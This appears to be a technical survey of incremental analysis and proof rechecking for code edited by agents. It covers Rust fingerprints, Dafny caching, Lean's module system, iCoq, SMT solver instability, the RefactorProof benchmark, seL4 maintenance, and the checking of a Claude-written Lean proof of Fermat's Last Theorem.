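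Other bugs do produce wrong results. The Rust compiler stores a fingerprint of each result, a 128-bit number computed from its contents. When the compiler has to recompute a result that it expects to stay the same, it can compare the new fingerprint with the stored one. Klock and Rousskov (2021) explain in *Announcing Rust 1.52.1* that making this check the default exposed bugs that had existed since incremental compilation became available in version 1.24. There were 32 reports, many of them duplicates, and the compiler team knew of one case in which the compiler had silently produced a wrong program. The team temporarily turned incremental compilation off by default.

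Klock and Rousskov explain that these bugs are hard to track down because people who see strange behaviour often make a small edit and rebuild, which can recompile enough code to hide the problem. Agents that respond to a failure by editing and trying again could hide it in the same way. The fingerprint check can't catch a result that the compiler should have recomputed but didn't, because it needs a recomputed result for comparison.

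Another approach is to prove that the algorithm is correct. *Scaling Inter-procedural Dataflow Analysis on the Cloud* (2024) includes a proof that its incremental analysis gives the same results as analysing the whole program from scratch. *Reusing Caches and Invariants for Efficient and Sound Incremental Static Analysis*, by Razafintsialonina, Bühler and colleagues, includes a proof of a weaker guarantee for a method they built into Eva, an analyser for C. When the method reanalyses a loop, it starts from the old fixpoint, even if the loop's code has changed, and continues until the result is stable. The new result always covers every possible execution, but it can be wider than necessary.

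A proof about an algorithm doesn't rule out bugs in the program that implements it. The analyser also has to match the old code to the new correctly. In a related project by Jana and colleagues, an edit renumbered some temporary variables, and the pointer analysis then reported changes in parts of the program that the edit couldn't affect. Comparing the incremental and full analyses also won't reveal a mistake that they share.

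### How much do accurate facts help an agent?

How long an agent should wait for correct facts depends partly on how useful those facts are. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured their usefulness to OpenAI's Codex agent in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*. They used static analysis to add comments to the code, listing which functions each function calls and is called by, along with links between classes and files. The agent searched the code as usual, and its instructions didn't mention the comments.

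The tasks came from SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported on GitHub. The agent had to find the functions that needed changing, but it couldn't edit anything.

| | SWE-bench Lite (274 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Found every relevant function in its top five, without comments | 83.2% | 61.9% |
| The same, with comments | 85.4% | 63.1% |
| Tool calls per task, without comments | 35.3 | 42.4 |
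| The same, with comments | 33.7 | 40.9 |

The comments also made the agent more consistent, roughly halving the spread in accuracy between runs when the researchers ran 50 of the Lite tasks ten times each. They increased the input text by about 10 percent. Adding facts about data flow and settings used still more text and brought little further improvement.

To test whether better searches led to better repairs, the researchers took the 80 Verified tasks where the two versions had chosen different functions. A separate repair agent fixed 48 of them when given the functions found with comments and 38 when given those found without. The ten extra repairs equal about two percentage points across all 500 tasks.

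The code didn't change during these tests, so they measure only the benefit of correct facts. In a project that agents edit continuously, a list of callers goes out of date as soon as someone adds a call in another file. The benefit was only a point or two, so outdated comments could cancel it even if they misled agents only occasionally.

### Wait, refuse or return an old answer

Waiting is the simplest choice when an update takes a second. For a ten-minute security scan, it may be better to return the last complete result, labelled with the code version it describes. The agent can then see the size of the verification lag and look up what has changed since that version. It still needs an accurate impact set to tell which old results those changes may affect.

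Weng and colleagues suggest labelling each piece of retrieved code with its commit, but they didn't test whether models would pay attention to the labels. A label is also less useful when an answer combines new source with an out-of-date call graph, because a warning doesn't make the two match. Shi argues that an agent generally can't tell from the contents whether such a mismatch is a real fault. If the agent needs the latest source, it can open the file separately and treat the labelled result as older evidence.

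*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a tool with a time limit on waiting should report a failure when the limit expires, and never silently return old evidence. A tool that stores search results under the search text alone can return an obsolete result even after the index has updated. A tool that relies on notifications of file changes should also compare its index with the files from time to time, in case it missed a notification.

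### Several agents with separate copies

Agents working in parallel often edit separate copies of a repository. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that two copies can start from the same commit but contain different uncommitted edits, so the commit alone doesn't identify the code. A tool could instead compute a fingerprint of all the files in a copy, including uncommitted edits, and store its answers under that fingerprint.

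Suppose one agent raises the cap in `readLength` to 6000 in its copy, while another shrinks the pool to 5000 bytes in a different copy. Each asks whether a single call to `load` can exhaust the pool. The correct answer is no in both copies, because `load` requests at most 6000 bytes from a pool of 8192 in the first and at most 4096 from a pool of 5000 in the second. A shared index that combined the first copy's cap with the second copy's pool size would report a fault that exists in neither copy and would become real only if both edits were merged.

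A separate index for each copy avoids this mixing but takes a lot of memory. Szabó's fully incremental prototype used up to 70 GB, so 100 agents could need 7,000 GB. Sharing the facts about the common starting commit and storing only each agent's differences would use less memory if most edits affect few facts. Codetrip doesn't support several processes writing to the same data directory.

An agent's memory of the code can also become outdated when it merges other agents' changes into its copy. Yu and colleagues assume that only the agent's own edits can cause this, so a system like StateTape would have to process merged changes as well.

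## How does a proof checker decide what to check again?

After an edit, a proof checker can skip any proof that doesn't depend on the change. How many it can skip depends mostly on how much of the program each proof could use. A proof that used only a function's contract still holds when someone rewrites the function's body, but the checker has to rerun any proof that used the body itself.

### Contracts and unfolded definitions

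Dafny and Verus normally check `load` against the contract of `readLength`, so when the body of `readLength` changes, they recheck only `readLength`, no matter how many callers it has.

In Lean or Rocq, a proof can also replace a function's name with its definition, which is called unfolding. Here is `readLength` in Lean, with one lemma and two proofs of the same theorem:

```
def readLength (b0 b1 : Nat) : Nat :=
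  min (256 * b0 + b1) 4096

theorem readLength_le (b0 b1 : Nat) : readLength b0 b1 ≤ 4096 := by
  unfold readLength
  omega

theorem load_by_lemma (b0 b1 : Nat) : readLength b0 b1 ≤ 8192 :=
  Nat.le_trans (readLength_le b0 b1) (by decide)

theorem load_by_unfolding (b0 b1 : Nat) : readLength b0 b1 ≤ 8192 := by
  unfold readLength
  omega
```

The first proof of the theorem uses the lemma much as a Dafny caller uses a contract. The second unfolds the definition of `readLength` and uses the `omega` tactic for the arithmetic. If the cap rises to 6000, the first proof fails along with the lemma, as in the earlier example. The second proof still works because 6000 is below 8192, but Lean has to rerun it to confirm this. Lean also has to rerun every other proof that unfolds `readLength`, however far away it is.

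Lean also unfolds definitions when it compares types. A buffer's type can include its length. Lean can evaluate `readLength 255 255` to 4096, so a buffer of `readLength 255 255` bytes has the same type as a buffer of 4096 bytes. Changing the cap can therefore cause a type error in a file that never refers to the cap.

Both designs appear in more than one family of tools. In Dafny, a function's body, unlike a method's, is normally visible to callers, so an edit to a function can affect its callers, their callers and so on. In Lean, an author can now hide a definition's body from other files.

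### Stored results in Dafny

*Fine-Grained Caching of Verification Results* (Leino and Wüstholz, 2015) describes a cache built for Dafny's code editor. Each method has one checksum for its own content and a second that also covers everything it depends on, including the contracts but not the bodies of the methods it calls. If the second checksum hasn't changed, the verifier reuses the old result. Changes to comments and spacing don't affect either checksum.

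A finer version of the cache works inside a method. Each statement's checksum covers the statement and everything that can run before it, so when someone edits one branch of an `if`, the solver doesn't have to check the other branch again.

The finer cache can also reuse work when a contract changes. Suppose `readLength` used to guarantee a result from 0 to 4096 and now guarantees 0 to 2000. In simplified form, the tool adds two lines to `load` before it calls the solver:

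```
size := readLength(header)       // new guarantee: 0 to 2000
a := (0 <= size <= 4096)         // the old guarantee
assume a ==> size <= 8192        // already proved in this case
assert size <= 8192
```

The new guarantee is stricter than the old one, so `a` is always true and the assertion follows immediately. If the edit had instead weakened the contract to 65,535, `a` would be false for sizes above 4096. The solver would have to check those sizes and would find a counterexample such as 9000.

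Leino and Wüstholz recorded eight sessions of experts doing ordinary work on programs of several hundred lines. The longest session had 255 versions of the program. In many sessions, caching whole methods made verification more than ten times faster. The finer cache saved a further 17 percent on average and 42 percent at best. It hardly helped in one session, probably because a single check that the tool couldn't skip took most of the time. In another, an edit to a function meant the verifier had to revisit 11 procedures, but the finer cache let it skip 400 of their 971 checks, which cut the time from 28 seconds to 14.

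An early version had the same problem as Reviser's text comparison. Small edits renamed automatically generated variables, which changed the checksums. Performance improved significantly once the translation from Dafny accounted for this.

Caching also reduced the number of timeouts. The solver doesn't recheck cached obligations, which protects unchanged code from solver instability. A clean machine has no cache, so the solver must check every obligation again and may time out on one that has been passing from the cache for weeks.

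When verification times out, Dafny by default reports only which method timed out. Its guide suggests splitting the method's assertions into batches that the solver checks separately. This shows which assertion is slow and can speed up verification.

### Recorded hints

A checksum is useless after even a slight change to an obligation. F*, another verification language that uses Z3, can record a hint each time a proof succeeds, listing the facts the solver used. On the next run, F* gives the solver only those facts, and if that fails it tries again with the full set. Leaving facts out can't make a false obligation provable, so an out-of-date hint only wastes time.

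*Accelerating Automated Program Verifiers by Automatic Proof Localization* (2025) describes a similar method that checks each assertion using only the facts its earlier proof needed. The first proof is no faster, because the tool needs a finished proof to identify those facts. The method speeds up later runs, for example after an edit or a solver upgrade. It should suit projects where agents trigger the same checks many times a day.

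### Selecting proofs in Rocq

iCoq, a tool from 2017, selects which proofs to run after each change to a project in Coq, as Rocq was then called. Celik, Palmskog and Gligoric, in *ICOQ*, explain that it keeps a graph of which definitions, statements and proofs use which others. After an edit, it finds the items whose content has changed, follows the graph to everything that depends on them, and checks only those proofs.

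In one iCoq example, a function called `alternate` interleaves two lists, and four lemmas describe the function and a related definition. When someone rewrites the function, iCoq rechecks three of the four proofs. One of the three only combines the other two lemmas, so it would almost certainly have passed. iCoq still reruns it because its statement mentions `alternate`, and the dependency graph doesn't record whether a proof depends on the function's body or just its name.

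Celik and colleagues tested iCoq on 24 successive versions of each of three large projects. "Full check" below is the average time to check a version from scratch, as continuous integration usually does. The last column compares iCoq with Coq's own tools on a developer's machine, where those tools can skip files unchanged since the last run.

| Project | Full check | With iCoq | Proofs run | Speed-up over skipping unchanged files |
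|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flocq (floating-point arithmetic) | 37 seconds | 13 seconds | 10% | 1.1 times |
| UniMath (mathematics) | 8.9 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 5% | 2.2 times |
| Verdi (distributed systems) | 22.6 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 7% | 2.6 times |

Much of the saving for Verdi came from the 16 versions that needed no proof checking. The first version needed a full check. For the other seven, iCoq was about five times as fast as a full check. One of those seven affected 1,693 of 2,697 proofs, and iCoq saved only 13 percent on it.

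iCoq can also skip a proof that it should have run. It doesn't track changes to custom tactics, so if someone edits a tactic, iCoq won't rerun the proofs that call it. Celik and colleagues give no formal guarantee that the selection is complete. The tool also hasn't kept up with Rocq: iCoq still requires a modified copy of Coq 8.5.3, a version from 2016.

iCoq relied on a feature of Coq 8.5 that processes a file's definitions and statements first and leaves most of its proofs for later. This works for proofs marked as opaque, which means that no other part of the project can look inside them. Other files can then use a lemma before anyone has checked its proof, at the risk that the proof turns out to be wrong. UniMath gained less than Verdi partly because many of its definitions weren't opaque, so Coq had to process them straight away. Current versions of Rocq have a similar option, which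 compiles statements into one kind of file and checks the proofs in a separate step.

### Rechecking while someone types

The feature in Coq 8.5 followed earlier work on Isabelle. Isabelle's editor treats the open files as one document and sends each edit to the prover, which keeps the results that the edit can't affect. The prover checks proofs in the background, so a slow proof doesn't delay checking of the lines below it. The slides *Regression Proving with Dependent Types* give Isabelle as an example of asynchronous proof checking.

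Lean's editor support uses a simpler rule. It reuses results strictly above the edit, sometimes down to individual proof steps, and processes the rest of the file again (Ullrich, 2026, *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline*). An edit near the end of a long file therefore takes much less work to recheck than one near the top. In April 2026, Lean's developers were still working on saving these results to disk, which would help agents that start a new Lean process for each check.

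### Lean's module system

Between files, Lean now works more like Dafny. Lean's module system divides each file into a public part, which other files can use, and a private part. Proofs are always private, and so are the bodies of definitions unless the author exposes them. According to the Lean manual, a change that affects only private content doesn't trigger rebuilds outside the file. This is the early cutoff described above, applied to the public part of a file.

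If `readLength` is in a module with its body hidden, proofs in other files can't unfold it and have to use the lemma `readLength_le` instead. Rewriting the cap then makes Lean reprocess only that module's file, as long as the lemma still holds. The author has to supply lemmas for every fact about the function that other files need, much as a Dafny programmer has to write a complete contract.

Imports can be private as well. In an example from Lean's developers, one file defines the real numbers using sequences of rational numbers from another file. The import is private and the definition's body is hidden, so a change to the sequences file can force a rebuild of the real numbers file, but usually not of the files that import the real numbers file.

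Code that runs during compilation is harder to isolate. Suppose a macro sorts a list of numbers while Lean compiles a file. Editing the sorting function could change the compiled result even if the function's type stays the same, so Lean can't treat the function's body as private in this case. Authors have to mark such code explicitly.

Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, adopted the module system in November 2025. Morrison (2025) announced the change with a recording of an instant rebuild after an edit to a proof in the middle of the library. Ullrich reports that 64 percent of Mathlib's data is private and that importing the library takes 48 percent less memory than before. A full build of its more than 9,000 files takes nine and a half minutes on a large server, using about 23 processor cores on average.

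Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Prove2Me* that Lean recompiles everything downstream of a changed file, even when only a proof has changed. This is true of files outside Lean's module system, but it contradicts the manual's description of files inside it. A module can import only other modules, so a project can't adopt the module system until the libraries it uses have done so.

### Search, elaboration and the kernel

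To check a file, Lean first elaborates the author's text into a complete formal proof by filling in omitted types and running tactics, some of which search for the steps they need. The kernel then checks each step of the finished proof. A person or an agent has to find the proof before Lean can check it, often after many failed attempts.

The kernel usually needs much less computation to check a proof than the search needs to find it, because the finished proof contains no failed attempts. If a proof has ten steps and there are five plausible choices at each, a search might have to try up to 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations, while the kernel checks ten steps.

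Recompiling a Lean file repeats the search for proofs as well as the kernel's check. The source of `readLength_le` calls `omega` but doesn't record the steps that `omega` found, so Lean has to find them again. The compiled file contains the finished proof, which a tool can send straight to the kernel. SMT-based verifiers such as Dafny usually accept the solver's answer without keeping a proof that a kernel could check. Unless they have stored the result, they have to repeat the whole search, so caches and hints are especially important for them.

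The kernel can be slow when the proof itself is a calculation. Two bytes have 65,536 possible values, so an author could prove `readLength_le` for real headers by having the kernel evaluate the function on every one. The proof would be a single line that needed no search, but the kernel would have to repeat all 65,536 calculations each time it checked the proof. Checking can also be slow when a finished proof is very large, or when the kernel has to unfold many definitions to compare two types.

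Lean can do such calculations faster with `native_decide`, which runs them as compiled code. The result then depends on the compiler as well as the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in one of Lean's functions for extracting part of a string. For a position far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Combining the two results gave a contradiction, from which one can prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean displayed its usual marks of success, although the list of axioms included an extra one from `native_decide`. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

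### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

In September 2026, Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a team of Claude agents had written in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines, not counting Mathlib.

The agents worked on Prove2Me, Chen and colleagues' platform. It stores each theorem's statement separately from its proofs, and nobody can edit a statement after publication. An agent can use a published theorem before anyone has proved it. The platform checks each new proof against the statements it uses, without rechecking the proofs of those statements. Over the 11 days, the agents proved about 115 theorems an hour, and none of those proofs required rebuilding the rest.

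This works better for mathematics than for most software because a correct theorem never needs to change. If a statement turns out to be wrong, an agent can publish a corrected one beside it. But a function like `readLength` changes whenever its requirements do. Each new version would count as a new object, and someone would have to prove the theorems about it again.

Checking proofs separately can also miss circular reasoning. If two theorems are each used in the other's proof, both could pass although neither has been proved. This is the same problem as the two unreachable functions that call each other, described earlier. On the night the platform marked the theorem as proved, a Claude agent told the team that the result still needed an independent check, including a test for circular proofs.

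The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later they built everything as a single project. About two weeks after the run, Claude wrote in an assessment that a clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores with 512 GiB of memory. That is at most 563 core-hours, or an average of 69 core-seconds per theorem. Writing the proof took about 45 times as long as the build, even though the build includes elaboration as well as kernel checking.

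Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, also compiled the code. The Next Web reports that compiling it took nearly twenty times as long as compiling Mathlib on a 96-core machine. The proof has five or six times as many lines as Mathlib, so each line took three to four times as long on average.

Working on each theorem in isolation probably contributed to this. By Claude's count, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the project, and more than 300 files declare the same basic lemma. Lean has to process every copy. About 11,700 files also set their own limits on how much computation Lean may do, up to 2,000 times the default.

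Given these times, the computing power needed depends heavily on what is checked again after each edit. If agents made 1,000 edits an hour and each one triggered a clean build, keeping up would take nearly 5,900 of these 96-core machines. If each edit changed only one theorem's proof, and only that proof was checked again at the average of 69 core-seconds, about 19 cores would be enough, not counting the time to load the files it imports.

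Compiled files from an older version of Lean don't work with a new one, so upgrading means rebuilding everything. Moving the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 also required changes to 26 percent of the proof files.

### A second kernel

After the build, Anthropic ran two more checks on the released files. Comparator, the tool mentioned earlier for proofs from untrusted sources, confirmed that the theorem was the intended one and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. It also ran the entire proof through Lean's kernel again. Then nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, accepted every declaration. Anthropic had modified nanoda to run faster but left its logical rules unchanged. Anthropic doesn't report a separate time for either check.

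Running the same kernel twice can reveal a problem in how the first build loaded or stored the proof, but a bug in the kernel would probably affect both runs. A second kernel with different code is unlikely to have the same bug, so a false proof would have to get past both. The two bugs that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026 make this second check more important. Lean's *Comparator* lists nanoda, a second kernel, as optional, so by default only Lean's own kernel checks the proof.

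A second kernel alone wouldn't have caught the string bug, because the compiled calculation reaches the kernel as an axiom, and kernels accept axioms without proof. Comparator guards against this by rejecting any axiom that isn't on an approved list. A second kernel also can't check whether a theorem's statement matches what its author meant, so comparator checks the statement against a separate reference file.

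Exploiting the July bugs required a malicious program, so Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating by asking an agent to list every line of the project that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent found about 100, which defined a convenience tactic. After inspecting them, he judged it extremely unlikely that the proof relied on an exploit.

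## How often does a code change break a proof?

A proof that passed before an edit can fail afterward for three reasons. The new code may be wrong. It may be correct but written in a way that the old proof doesn't fit. Or nothing relevant may have changed, but the SMT solver fails to find a proof it found before. Edits to `readLength` from the message-reading program can cause all three kinds of failure.

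| Edit to `readLength` | Is the code still right? | What fails | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the cap | No | Any proof that the result is at most 4096 | The code |
| Move the body into a helper function | Yes | A Lean proof that unfolds `readLength` | The proof |
| Rename `n` to `len` | Yes | Possibly the solver, which may time out | The query or the solver's settings |

The error message often doesn't show which of these happened. In Lean, the first two edits can both produce an error that the `omega` tactic couldn't prove the goal. An agent that misreads the failure might rewrite correct code to suit an old proof.

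When an edit isn't meant to change behaviour, one way to check whether it introduced a fault is to prove that the old and new versions return the same result for every input. If they do, only the proof needs work.

### RefactorProof

*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) used equivalence proofs of this kind to measure how often a correct edit breaks a proof. Its benchmark, RefactorProof, starts from VERINA, a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, of which 185 compiled in their setup. A script refactored each program (rewrote it without changing what it does) in up to five ways. Each variant then had to be proved equivalent to the original in Lean, and 458 passed.

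The researchers ran the old proof against each variant. They kept the specification and the proof identical to the last byte, and they put the equivalence proof in a separate file so that the old proof couldn't use it. For task i with mᵢ variants, the survival rate is

rᵢ = (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if the old proof passes on variant j and 0 if it fails. The overall rate is the average over the N tasks that have a proof:

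PSR = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ

Suppose a proof survives two of three variants of one task, and another proof survives one of two variants of a second task. The survival rates are 67 and 50 percent. The overall rate is their average, 58 percent, because each task counts equally, however many variants it has.

VERINA's developers had written reference proofs for 46 of the tasks. Mandiga and Li also tested proofs from three provers, which are language models trained to write Lean proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had proved 31 tasks, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B 29, and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B 26.

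| Change to the program | Variants | Reference proofs that survive | Provers' proofs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the result a name with `let`, then return it | 180 | 100% | 100% |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 178 | 2.2% | 10.0–25.0% |
| Swap two operands, such as `a + b` to `b + a` | 50 | 18.2% | 54.5–60.6% |
| Invert an `if` and exchange its branches | 32 | 66.7% | 87.5–100% |
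| Move the `else` branch into a helper function | 18 | 18.2% | 20.0–25.0% |
| All changes | 458 | 47.9% | 59.3–64.6% |

The overall survival rates depend heavily on the mix of edits. Every proof survived the `let` change, which accounts for 180 of the variants. Without those variants, the survival rate for the reference proofs falls from 47.9 to 11.5 percent, and the provers' rates fall to between 32.0 and 43.8 percent. Mandiga and Li class the two kinds of helper extraction as structural changes. The reference proofs survived only 4.3 percent of those changes, and the provers' proofs survived 13.3 to 26.8 percent.

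### Why a helper function breaks a proof

Mandiga and Li illustrate this with a task called `lastDigit`. Here is a minimal function of that kind, with a proof that starts by unfolding the definition, as 45 of the 46 reference proofs do:

```
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10

theorem lastDigit_lt (n : Nat) : lastDigit n < 10 := by
  unfold lastDigit
  omega
```

After unfolding, the goal is `n % 10 < 10`, which `omega` can prove. Now move the body into a helper:

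```
private def lastDigitHelper (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := lastDigitHelper n
```

The same proof now unfolds `lastDigit` and gets the goal `lastDigitHelper n < 10`. The proof doesn't unfold the helper, so `omega` can't use the fact that the number is a remainder, and it fails. The real reference proof for `lastDigit` stopped at a similar point, with an error that the simplifying tactic `simp` had made no progress. The proof of `readLength_le` in the previous section would break in the same way.

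DeepSeek-Prover's proof of `lastDigit` survived. It relied on Lean's ability to compare two expressions by unfolding as many definitions as necessary, which a proof can do with a line like this:

```
have h : lastDigit n = n % 10 := rfl
```

The line still works with the helper in place, and the rest of the proof can use `n % 10` as before. Proofs with such a line survived at least one structural change in all six tasks where they occurred. The provers' other proofs did so in 6 of 31 tasks.

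The same line can fail when an edit changes the formula itself, for example by swapping two operands. For these edits and those that inverted conditions, proofs with such a line survived in none of three tasks, while proofs that gave the definition to `simp` survived in 17 of 19. The counts are small, and Mandiga and Li looked for the pattern only after seeing which proofs survived, but the results suggest that no single style of proof survives every kind of edit.

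Proofs can also depend on details generated by tools. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, gives the example of Coq's `intros` tactic, which names a theorem's assumptions automatically. A small change to the theorem can change those names, and later steps that use the old names may then fail. Soot's numbered variables caused much the same problem for Reviser.

### Many broken proofs are easy to fix

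Adding one name repairs the example:

```
unfold lastDigit lastDigitHelper
```

Mandiga and Li tried this kind of edit on the 139 of 142 structural failures where the proof had a suitable line. It fixed 51 of 54 reference proofs and 58 of 85 provers' proofs, and the typical fix changed two tokens on one line. The reference proofs broke more often but were easier to repair. A low survival rate can greatly exaggerate the work an edit causes. The rate still matters for a merge queue, which would reject the change until a person or tool repaired the proof.

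The experiment is weak evidence about whether people or models write proofs that better survive edits. On the 21 to 25 tasks that had both a reference proof and a prover's proof, the provers' proofs had survival rates 15.6 to 20.3 percentage points higher. But the reference proofs were written to show that the benchmark was correct, not to withstand edits. The shared tasks were also very simple, with no recursion and a median program length of one line.

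The provers are well behind the best models of late 2026. They are open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and even with five attempts per task they proved only 14 to 16 percent of the tasks in VERINA. The Claude agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem might write proofs that survive code changes more often, or less often if those proofs rely on more details of the code.

Whether a proof survives a code change also depends partly on which valid proof the prover happened to produce. When a prover had produced several valid proofs of the same task, at least one variant broke some of them but not others in 54 to 71 percent of cases. An agent could therefore write several proofs, test them on a few automatic refactorings and keep the one that breaks least often. Mandiga and Li didn't test this strategy.

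Real projects also involve edits that RefactorProof leaves out, such as reordering a function's arguments or changing how a program represents its data. Even among the simple swaps, Lean's automatic search certified only 50 of 122 candidates. Nearly all the rejected swaps were recursive. They may well have been correct, but proving that often requires induction, which the search didn't attempt.

### How a new name can change a solver's answer

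To rule out a counterexample, the solver supposes that one exists and looks for a contradiction. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, reduced one unstable case to two facts:

1. A(0) or B(0) is true.
2. For every number x, A(x) and B(x) are both false.

These contradict each other when x is 0, but Z3 can't try every number. It applies the general rule to a number only when its search involves A for that number. If Z3 first sets A(0) to true, it applies the rule to 0 and finds the contradiction. If it first sets B(0) to true, the first fact is already satisfied, so Z3 ignores A(0), never applies the rule, and returns "unknown". Half of the possible search orders lead to a proof.

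The order in which Z3 searches for a proof can depend on names. In a Dafny query that Cebeci and colleagues studied, Z3 sorted the parts of each "or" by name, and Dafny's settings made it try the leftmost part first. Z3 found the proof with every random seed when the query used its original names, but failed with every seed when the names were standardised.

### What Mariposa measured

In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) were the first to measure this instability systematically in program verification. They took 17,043 queries from six finished projects. For each query, they made 60 versions by shuffling the order of the facts, 60 by renaming symbols and 60 by changing the solver's random seed. None of these changes affects the query's meaning. They called a query unstable, roughly, if Z3 proved between 5 and 95 percent of its versions within 60 seconds.

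With the newest Z3 at the time, 2.6 percent of the queries were unstable. The table also includes later results from *Cazamariposas*, in which Zhou, Shah and colleagues tested ten Verus projects with a 10-second limit.

| Projects | Queries | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| All six Mariposa projects | 17,043 | 2.6% |
| Komodo, a security monitor, in Dafny | 2,054 | 5.0% |
| Part of Komodo, rebuilt in Serval | 773 | 0.5% |
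| Ten Verus projects | 7,584 | 0.9% |

Serval restricts programs to a simpler logic that, for example, requires every loop to have a fixed limit. That may explain its low rate, although the two versions of Komodo also differ in other ways. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports even lower rates in two Verus projects: none of 363 queries in IronKV and 5 of 1,472 in Splinter.

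A few percent can cause trouble on almost every run. The Dafny version of Komodo had 103 unstable queries. Suppose an edit disturbs all of them, and each still passes 95 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all 103 pass is about 1 in 200. Most edits disturb far fewer queries, and a cache protects those that haven't changed. But a solver upgrade can affect every query at once, including those that haven't changed.

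Upgrades did cause many failures in the Mariposa projects. Between Z3 versions 4.8.5 and 4.8.8, 285 stable queries became unstable. Zhou and colleagues searched the 1,453 commits between the two versions and traced 192 of these queries to two commits. Both commits made small changes to how Z3 ordered the parts of an "or", and Z3's developers have since merged a fix.

In the two projects tested with time limits of up to 150 seconds, Z3 proved more queries when given more time, but the unstable share stayed about the same. Dafny and F* had long let users test for instability by trying different random seeds, but this method missed many unstable queries. In the Dafny version of Komodo, 37 percent of the unstable queries showed up only when the researchers shuffled the facts.

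The rates are probably higher during development, because Mariposa's queries came from finished code in which people had already fixed the most troublesome proofs. The hardest proofs may also be the most fragile. Evans and colleagues studied queries from other kinds of tools and found that harder queries had run times that varied more relative to their average.

### Remedies for instability

Unstable queries tend to fail in one of two ways. Either the solver applies too few of the rules it was given and returns "unknown" within seconds, or it applies far too many and times out. In the Mariposa queries that Cazamariposas examined, the median number of rule applications was 4,587 in the quick failures and 270,396 in the timeouts.

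The fix in Z3 5.0 helps with quick failures. Cebeci and colleagues tested 55 queries, and the number that switched between "proved" and "unknown" fell from 27 to 4. Timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779 in 5,500 runs. Since 447 of the 545 unstable Mariposa queries in the Cazamariposas tests failed by timing out, most of the instability in those projects probably remains.

Timeouts often happen because irrelevant facts misdirect the solver's search. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024) attribute 78 percent of the instability they studied to such facts. Their tool, Shake, removes some of these facts before the solver starts, which reduced instability by 29 percent with Z3. Another group tried rewriting every query into a standard form. This reduced instability by 20 percent in one project but raised it by 76 percent in another,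 and raised it slightly overall.

Cazamariposas instead looks for the cause of a particular failure. It compares a passing version of the query with a failing one, finds the rules that the solver used too much or too little, and tests possible changes. It stabilised 431 of 615 unstable queries, 375 of them by changing how the solver handled a single rule. The tool changes the query, so a person or an agent still has to make the corresponding change in the source code, for example by hiding a function's definition from the proof.

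Another option is to run several orderings of the same query at once. They all mean the same thing, so proving any one of them is enough. If half of all orderings succeed and the attempts are independent, five attempts find a proof 97 percent of the time. This can also save a lot of time. Evans and colleagues found queries that took nearly 16 minutes in their original order and almost no time in the best one. But a false obligation would use five times as much computing power before the verifier gave up.

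Cebeci and colleagues conjecture that most of the instability people encounter comes from engineering problems that developers can fix. They investigated 11 unstable queries and traced six to bugs in Z3, two to unsuitable settings, and three to differences between how Z3 treats rules and how the verifiers' developers expected it to treat them. They didn't choose the queries systematically, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, and each query took several days of expert work. In *Instability Track for SMT-COMP*, Shah, Zhou and colleagues propose judging stability in the annual solver competition, which would give developers a stronger reason to look for such problems.

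### Breakage in large proof projects

Artificial edits can't show how often real edits break proofs. The iCoq tests described earlier provide some limited evidence. Only 7 of Verdi's 23 updates needed any proof checking, so at most 7 could have broken an existing proof.

seL4, an operating system kernel verified in Isabelle, has the longest maintenance record. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that it originally had 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proofs and supporting material. Adding reply capabilities, which let one program answer a message from another, took about a person-year of re-verification. *Proof Repair* (Ringer, 2021) reports that verifying seL4 took over 20 person-years, so re-verifying it for this one feature took up to 5 percent as much work.

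Most changes seem to have been easier. Gerwin Klein (2015), one of the seL4 project's leaders, wrote on its mailing list that the team had updated the proofs continually since 2009, which was significant work but sustainable. He called predicting how much work a change would take "a bit of a black art". A change to something central could invalidate much of the proof, though the team hadn't seen this very often.

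The team chose its changes partly to avoid damaging the proofs. It tried out new, unverified features on an experimental branch, where some stayed for a long time. According to a 2013 review quoted in *QED at Large*, verification created "a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel". Agents that ignored the proofs when editing would probably break them more often. But Klein pointed out that the verified code had no implementation bugs to fix, which removes a common reason for editing.

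The work grew as more people used seL4 on different hardware. In *Adapting to demand*, the proof engineers describe a shift from writing new proofs about a fairly stable kernel to adapting old ones to "rapid and sometimes radical changes", including support for several processors and for real-time systems.

A small addition to a specification can affect proofs throughout a project. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes extending seL4's specification to record which memory addresses the kernel has touched. Hundreds of lemmas relied on certain operations leaving the system's state unchanged. The record was part of that state, so those lemmas no longer held wherever an operation added an address to it. The researchers built tools to identify functions that changed only the record, so that they could repair many of these proofs in the same way. They had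 made little progress on another large group, the refinement proofs.

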